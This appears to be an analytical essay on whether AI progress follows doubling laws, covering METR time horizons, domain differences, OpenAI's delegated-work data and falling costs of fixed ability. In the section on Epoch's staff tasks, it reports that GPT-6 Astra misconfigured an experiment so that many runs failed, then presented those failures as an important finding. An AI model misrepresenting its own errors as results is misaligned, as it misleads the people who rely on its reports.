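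Defenders also point to similar trends on other sets of tasks. Witkin replies in Transformer that those sets have the same faults: annotators guessed many of the completion times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. Such shared faults are a good reason not to count each trend as independent confirmation, but they don't easily explain the steady doubling. Guesswork alone would scatter the points. Tuning could produce a steady rise, but the horizon would then be growing faster than ability on work that nobody has tuned for.

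### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple explanation of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of finishing then decays like a radioactive substance, with the horizon as the half-life:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a two-hour horizon completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. It completes 80% of tasks that take about 39 minutes, or 0.32 of its horizon, and 99% of tasks that take just under two minutes, or about a seventieth of its horizon.

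This model is useful for a doubling law because it defines what has doubled. An agent with twice the horizon makes fatal mistakes half as often per hour of work, and failure rates have a true zero, so ratios between them are meaningful. The model also explains how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in task length. If an agent gets 90% of its steps right and can't recover from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing about 6.6 steps. At 95%, that rises to about 13.5 steps.

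METR's results don't fit the simplest version. If GPT-5's failures came purely from chance, six attempts at a task near its horizon would all succeed or all fail only about one time in twenty. In fact, all six had the same result on about two-thirds of such tasks. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian find that in 83% of sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Some tasks seem to be easy for models and others impossible, even when both take people equally long.

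Ord's model could still be roughly right on average if each task has its own failure rate. The longer tasks that a model completes would then mostly be those with low failure rates, so its success rate would fall more gently with task length than a half-life predicts. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should have been nearly four hours, but METR's fit put it at little over one. Part of this gap comes from the fit. With the failures on easy tasks removed, the 50% and 80% horizons were 9 hours and just over 2, which is closer to Ord's ratio.

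### Equal multiples and equal steps

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether both increases make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

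Researchers found that tasks get fairly steadily harder for AI as they get longer, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. A tenfold increase in length within that range therefore adds much less difficulty than a tenfold increase beyond it.

To see what this does to a trend, suppose that difficulty rises by one unit whenever a task doubles in length, except that the four doublings from 2 to 32 minutes add only one unit between them. A series of models gains one unit of ability every six months:

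| Time | Horizon | Doublings in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 minute | – |
| 6 months | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 12 months | 32 minutes | 4 |
| 18 months | 64 minutes | 1 |

Ability grows at a constant rate throughout, but for six months the horizon seems to grow much faster. In the real data, much of the effect is on GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

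Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates predict held-out results better than METR's do. But when they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into time, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. The straight line on the chart may therefore be a better record of ability, measured as the log-odds of success, than of time. This is a mild problem for the doubling claim, because log-odds have no true zero and so can't meaningfully double until they are converted into time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than a day.

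Other critics think the exponential trend comes from converting models' scores into human working time. The share of METR's tasks that models complete rises in roughly straight lines when plotted against release date, and each gain of six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. They argue that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, so a slightly harder problem multiplies the time a person needs by a constant factor rather than adding a fixed number of minutes. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions broadly support this. If so, a model that improves by equal steps will complete tasks that take people exponentially longer, and the curve reflects human task times as much as AI progress.

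These critics add that the horizon gives absurd results as a measure of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. By this measure, the 426-minute gain from one minor version would be a bigger advance than all previous AI research.

This is a strong objection to treating the horizon as a measure of capability, but not to saying that the horizon doubles. Anything that doubles adds as much in its latest doubling as in its entire previous history. This was also true of the number of components on a chip, and nobody found it absurd, because they took the number only as a count of components. The horizon can likewise be taken only as a measure of working time. Working time has a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one, however length relates to capability.

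Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can do, because a model with a one-hour horizon can already do thousands of one-hour tasks in a day if someone divides up the work. A longer horizon saves the effort of dividing the work, checking the pieces and putting them together. This saving can be very valuable, but it need not double each time the horizon does. Defenders are therefore less convincing if they go further and argue that time is the right unit because employers pay for labour by the hour.

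### Exponential or faster

A constant doubling time and a slowly shrinking one look much alike at first. Compare a horizon that doubles every four months with one whose first doubling takes four months and each later doubling 10% less time than the one before:

| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | About 400-fold |
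| 36 | 512-fold | Nearly 4-million-fold |

After a year the two curves differ by about 30%, far less than the uncertainty in a single recent model's horizon. In January 2026, for example, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. After three years the difference is very large, and at 40 months the second curve reaches infinity.

METR fitted an exponential curve, a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, to data on models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR has also seen no sign of growth slowing down. But the bend in the trend came late in the period covered, so the comparison left out most of the models that followed it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the revised data. They described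 the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The test suite itself may cause part of the bend. Its shortest tasks are single actions, while most of the others need many actions in a row. A small gain in accuracy per step can bring a much larger gain on long tasks, as it does with multi-step calculations. Critics note that the trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered the single actions, and suspect this is because the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Kwa and colleagues had checked for a related problem by leaving out the shortest tasks, and the trend for 2023 to 2025 then agreed with the longer trend since 2019. This is some evidence that the shortest tasks don't distort the overall rate, but it doesn't explain the later bend.

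The fixed 50% success rate also matters, because people too fail more often on longer tasks. On a very long task, succeeding half the time may be a higher standard than people themselves meet. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which a model is as reliable as a person, and argues that METR's horizons probably understate the rate of progress. By that definition, the horizon becomes infinite once a model is more reliable than people at every length, so it must eventually exceed any exponential if AI keeps improving. These horizons depend heavily on which people set the standard, but the date of human-level performance is less sensitive to that choice. In the same analysis, a stronger human baseline moved the date only from early to late 2026.

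The data are therefore good enough to reject linear growth in the horizon and to show that it has grown faster since about 2024. They can't yet distinguish a single step up to a faster exponential from a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) slightly favours the single step, because it is longer than the 89 days METR had measured for models since 2024, and a shrinking doubling time should have fallen below 89 days by now. But the new figure comes from a different set of tasks, and the last change of tasks alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

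## Whether the trend holds across domains and in real work

METR's chart covers mostly software tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. If ability depends on context, other kinds of work should have different horizons. Under a doubling law, the horizon *h* at time *t* is given by log₂ *h* = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*T*, where *h*₀ is the starting horizon and *T* is the doubling time. A different context might change *h*₀, which moves the trend line up or down, or *T*, which changes its slope.

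Suppose AI has a horizon of eight hours on benchmark tasks, doubling every four months, and a horizon of 15 minutes on office work. The benchmark horizon is then 32 times as long, a gap of five doublings. If the office horizon also doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in 20 months. If it doubles only once a year, it will take five years, and the gap will have grown to more than 300-fold after the first 20 months.

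### Doubling times in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. It used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
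| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

AI's performance on computer use was about two years behind its performance on the intellectual tasks but was improving at a similar rate. Poor tools may explain part of the lag, since 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks.

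Self-driving has improved much more slowly than mathematics. The horizon on practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months, which is roughly a hundredfold increase over 20 months. Self-driving improved twofold in the same period. SPEC could combine many programs into one measure of computer speed because their speeds rose more or less together. Mathematics and self-driving improved at such different rates that their average would not describe progress in either.

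METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, which is consistent with a separate doubling law for each domain. But it warns that the result from any single benchmark is noisy. Several benchmarks had no data on how long their tasks take humans, so the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the times for one set of mathematics problems by attempting questions from it. Benchmark designers may also prefer fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster than it is. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly feature in these benchmarks.

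Self-driving was the only domain in the comparison that did not rely on a benchmark, and it improved the most slowly. The self-driving data covers one company's product and one kind of work, so it is weak evidence about real work in general. METR said it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was a constant factor or a difference in growth rate.

### When longer tasks are not harder

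In some domains a time horizon makes little sense, because longer tasks are barely harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. From that trend, METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below half only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long film may depend on just a few moments in it, so answering it doesn't necessarily take more steps. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, measuring only the length of the relevant footage, and still found no clear link between length and success. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

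The strength of this link between task length and difficulty also affects the doubling time. Suppose models in two domains make the same progress, so that their odds of success on every task rise 1.8-fold. In one domain, doubling a task's length divides the odds by 1.8, so the horizon doubles once. In the other, doubling the length divides the odds by only 1.16, so the horizon doubles four times. When METR estimated the horizon on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it grew faster if METR assumed a typical link than if it used the stronger link it had measured.

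This makes it hard to calculate a doubling time from the broadest study of ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens and colleagues (2026) took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI succeeded about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose from about 1 to about 1.9 in 15 months.

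If doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8, the horizon doubled only once in those 15 months. If it divides them by 1.16, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, matching METR's latest figure for software. Mertens and colleagues found that the link between length and success varied so widely that it was "not portable across labor market domains", so the same improvement could look slow in one occupation and fast in another.

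Success rates also varied by occupation, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, so these figures don't show that AI is better at repair work than at legal work. The study also found that newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, which is more useful for the question of slope. The "rising tide" in the title refers to this broad, steady progress, as opposed to sudden gains on one group of tasks after another.

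### Tasks that need judgment

Automatic marking probably overstates AI's ability. A program can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that call for judgment.

In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five tasks.

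Models are nevertheless improving at designing tests. METR described the designs of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". METR found none of them useful, but a design can be passable without being worth anyone's time. These labels only rank the designs, so we can't tell from them whether the year's progress was faster or slower than progress in programming. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

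### OpenAI's record of delegated work

OpenAI has data closer to what employers care about, because its researchers hand real work to AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
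|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

The figures cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the overall success rate can change with those choices even if the agents get no better or worse. The agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the other kind. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If they learn what the agents are good at and make monitoring three-quarters of the total, it rises to 65.5%. It is just as plausible that researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, and then the success rate understates progress.

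Agents also still need a good deal of human help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

The two rows of the table are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon. Treat the tasks in each row as if they all took the geometric midpoint of the range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates. The results depend a great deal on the success rate one asks for:

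| Required success | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

These figures are crude, especially those for 80%, which rely on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. The 50% and 80% horizons moved apart because the curve became flatter. In March, the odds of success on the longer tasks were half the odds on the shorter ones, and by October they were almost two-thirds as high. A flatter curve falls from 80% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths.

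METR says the lengths of tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% and 80% success have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If these trends differ in OpenAI's internal work, someone who needs a reliable agent will see much slower progress than someone who can check the results and discard half of them.

### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the 80% standard and concludes that the best-known charts are badly misleading. The comparison converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon one would expect METR to measure. For matched models, the expected horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as the one Naam derives from Google's data. For *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, the ratios are 111 and 114.

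Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model available on 1 September 2026. The conversion gives that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the crude estimate of 16 minutes above.

If the time horizon for real work doubles at METR's latest rate, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months. Naam rejects that reading and argues that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

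The objection to the index looks strong. METR's direct measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. Doubling every 3.6 months, that would reach four or five hours by September, far short of 26.7 hours. Leaving out the model's failures on very easy tasks doubles the starting figure and gives about eight hours by September. Compared with an internal horizon of 12 minutes, the gap would then be 20- to 40-fold instead of 133-fold. The objection therefore reduces Naam's gap, but the gap is still very large.

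The objection about Anthropic is hard to assess because, as Naam complains, the company has published much less about its internal use of AI. METR examined some of Anthropic's internal data and found that AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence. If Anthropic is ahead, that would raise the real-work line, but it would change the line's slope only if Anthropic's internal horizon were also growing faster.

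Impossible tasks affect the slope of the trend most. A researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing or the underlying idea is wrong. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length, however good it becomes. The 50% horizon could still keep doubling while the 80% horizon doesn't, and OpenAI's figures roughly fit this pattern.

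Naam's numbers are reasonable as a description of working life, since an employer might count a failed task as a failure whatever the reason. They are weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, unless someone also measures how often a skilled person would fail at the same tasks. A good employee usually notices an impossible request and says so, and an agent could get credit for doing the same.

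### Work that people grade

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a list of requirements based on the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

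Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the requirements AI meets may be the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

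The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, it crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

In November, Hong reported that six models had all failed to meet the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index. Even the best benchmark scores were therefore not enough for this work, but the two rounds were too close together to show how fast AI is improving at it.

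If the testers drop tasks that AI has mastered, scores on such a test understate the progress an employer would notice. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

The Remote Labor Index is stricter, counting a freelance project as automated only if human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% in 2026. This sixfold rise came on work that no program can grade. Better software around the newer models explains some of it, but Fable 5 also automated almost twice as many projects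 as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%), which also had improved software. The automation rate can double at most twice more, because it can't exceed 100%.

### A parallel line or a slower one

Sceptics have good reason to expect slower progress in real work than on benchmarks, because reinforcement learning favours the easily checked tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. If it does not, the gap between performance on benchmarks and in real work will grow.

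But computer use improved about as fast as programming, though it started far behind, and the freelance projects show that AI can improve quickly on work that only people can grade. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon also seems to have doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6. If both rates continued, the gap between the two horizons would double about once a year. So at moderate reliability, the evidence suggests growth somewhat slower than the benchmark trend but still fast. At 80% success, growth looks much slower, though nobody yet knows how much of that is due to impossible tasks.

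Seven months of one company's records can't settle whether the trend holds in real work, and a longer record would need better controls. Researchers would have to choose a set of real tasks in advance, so that changes in what people delegate to AI couldn't affect the result. Skilled people would need to attempt the same tasks, to show which ones are impossible, and graders shouldn't know whether a person or an AI did the work. Researchers would also have to run old models alongside new ones and keep tasks in the set after AI had mastered them.

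METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares how quickly people work with two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure has a clear meaning because it is a ratio of working times. But the pilot covered only one task, and a script's running time is as easy to measure as anything in a benchmark. The same experiment on work that needs judgment would be far more informative.

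The time needed to tell two trends apart depends on how much their slopes differ. Over one year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold, while one that doubles every 19 months grows by only about half. That difference would be clear even if the measurements could be wrong by a factor of two. A horizon that doubles every five months grows about fivefold in a year, which could easily be mistaken for tenfold growth given the same measurement error. Distinguishing those two would take about two years, by which time the faster one would have grown a hundredfold and the slower one 28-fold.

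## Trends in the cost of a fixed level of ability

Time horizons and index scores are attempts to measure how much AI's ability has grown. A forecaster can avoid measuring that growth by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much money, computation or model size it takes to reach it. All three are ratio quantities, and an ordinal scale of ability is enough to judge whether a new model does at least as well as an old one. Moore's 1965 argument was also about cost, specifically cost per component.

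If a price falls *f*-fold every year, it halves every 12/log₂ *f* months. At the tenfold yearly fall that Altman claimed, the price halves about every 3.6 months. An answer that costs a dollar today would cost 50 cents after 3.6 months, 25 cents after 7.2 months and 10 cents after a year.

METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon is also 3.6 months, or tenfold per year, but the time horizon doesn't measure price. If every AI company cut its prices tenfold tomorrow, no model's time horizon would change. If one company released a model with twice the horizon at ten times the price, the longest horizon would double, but no old task would get cheaper. It is easy to mistake similar rates for independent confirmation of each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months side by side, but the first is for the compute used to train models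 and the last comes from the prices of running them.

### The price of a benchmark score

In 2025, Epoch AI measured the price of reaching set scores on six benchmarks. For each score, its researchers went through the models in order of release and kept every model that reached the score more cheaply than all earlier ones. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. These are the models they kept for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

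| Release | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the actual price fell 46-fold in the eleven weeks after Mistral Large came out and then hardly changed for seven months. The level of ability is also very low, since GPT-4 scored 33% and guessing would score 25%.

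Across the six benchmarks, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure comes from the same science questions at GPT-4o's score of 53%, and is based on four models released within seven months.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models, whose price per token is misleading because they write far more tokens per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included them by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on the whole test by its price per token. It found that the price of achieving a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, there were too few models to establish that the price had fallen.

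*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, is the main 2026 update. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, it finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). That is about 80-fold a year, so the fall in this example, as in Altman's, is much steeper than the overall trend.

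The rate is different again when ability is measured by a single composite score. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and reports that the cost of a fixed level of ability fell thirtyfold in the year to August 2026.

| Source | Level held fixed | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Scores on six benchmarks | 50-fold (median) | 2.1 months |
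| Gundlach and colleagues | Scores on three benchmarks | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Roodman | Scores on five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| CatalystNeuro | Composite index | 30-fold | 2.4 months |

### Why old levels get cheaper more slowly

The rate also varies within a single benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The price halved in under two and a half months in the highest band and in almost sixteen months in the lowest.

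A likely reason is that even the cheapest models can now reach the low scores, so the price of a low score can fall only as fast as the price of those models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices in the economy tier halve every 1.1 years. That is a 1.9-fold fall per year, close to the 1.7-fold fall in the lowest band. The stall in the GPT-4 prices after May 2024 also fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the price of any one level falls very fast when the level is new and much more slowly later, and the overall trend stays steep because researchers keep adding new levels.

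A single halving time would apply to every level only if each new generation of models cut the cost of every score by the same factor, a condition that METR (2026) describes in a note on metrics. The price bands show that this hasn't happened, which supports a weaker form of the sceptics' point about context. How fast the price falls depends on the tasks and level chosen, but it has fallen for nearly every choice researchers have tried.

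### Efficiency, margins and competition

A customer's price includes the seller's profit, so it can fall without any technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes using open-weight models. Any company can run these models, so competition should leave little profit in their price. They treated the faster fall among other models as the effect of competition, and took the yearly fall in hardware costs, about 30%, from earlier work. Their estimates for the cheapest models at each level give this breakdown, in which the last three columns multiply to the first:

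| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 |

Prices fell more than twice as fast for mathematics, but the remainder, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, is about the same. This suggests that the underlying technical progress varies less than prices do, although the uncertainty is large enough that the match could be chance. The result also depends on including only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain.

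Prices can also fall suddenly. The investor Tunguz reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, either to win customers or because it had found a much cheaper way to run the model. At Roodman's average rate, a fall of that size would take seven and a half months.

Token counts, unlike prices, aren't affected by profit margins. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. But token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because larger models need more computation per token.

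### The compute needed to train a model

Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less compute than it used to. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They found that the compute needed to predict the text equally well halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14), a nearly threefold reduction each year. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over those years than better algorithms did.

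Later estimates are mostly higher but very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a separate trend line for each of several capability levels. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, reviews such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and guesses that the yearly fall is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

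Ho gives an example of how badly this method can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would mean that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fivefold every month, or about 240 million-fold (5¹²) a year.

It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from new algorithms. Ho thinks much of it may come from better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so it is a fair measure of the compute needed to catch up with an existing model, but not of the compute needed to reach that level of ability for the first time.

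The saving from a better algorithm can also depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To get the same result, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute for models trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A developer who only trained larger transformers would therefore seem to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains, in logarithmic terms. Gains that come mostly from rare jumps like this one give little reason to expect a constant halving time.

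### The densing law

Model size is another cost, because a smaller model is usually cheaper to run. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's capability density as

*ρ* = *N*′ / *N*

where *N* is the model's number of parameters and *N*′ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. To find *N*′, Xiao and colleagues fitted one curve from the size of their reference models to their loss on the test answers, and another from loss to benchmark score.

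They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks, and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model matched a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. A later version of the work, with data up to April 2025, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

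The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so any effective size in the billions is an extrapolation. Effective size also assumes a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density just by training it on more text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens predicts text as well as one with 19 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The smaller model's density is therefore 2.7, equivalent to nearly five months of progress under the densing law, although both models use the same methods. The smaller model takes less compute to run but about five and a half times as much to train.

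*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether the densing law also holds for remembering facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, accuracy among models of the same size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than 2 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the five benchmarks behind the law test reasoning, mathematics or programming, so the paper goes too far in describing this result as falsifying the law. The result does show that a small new model can match a large old one at reasoning while knowing far fewer facts.

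### A cheap match and a moving frontier

Price comparisons also have the problem of construct validity, because a cheap model that ties with an expensive one on science questions may be much worse at other work. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that tuning models to benchmarks had become more common since 2024. Roodman finds that the price of AI has fallen faster than the price of electricity ever did, but two models with the same score may not be as interchangeable as kilowatt-hours from different sellers.

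The price of a fixed level of ability does not show how far the best models have advanced. METR notes that a score has a finite cost only for a model that can reach it. In 2020, for example, no language model could solve long-open mathematical problems at any price. A price series starts only when some model reaches the level, and the price could keep falling for years after the best models had stopped improving.

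The best results have become more expensive to achieve, while older results have become cheaper to match. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if, for example, computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore have seen much slower progress on that benchmark than the record scores suggest.

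### Growth in inputs and growth in ability

The steadiest doubling trend in AI is in the resources developers use to build models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four- to sixfold a year, which is narrow for this field. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year. Together, these would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth.

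This trend could slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Developers have economic reasons to limit runs to about nine months, a length they would reach around 2027 on current trends. They could still make up the difference by using more chips at once.

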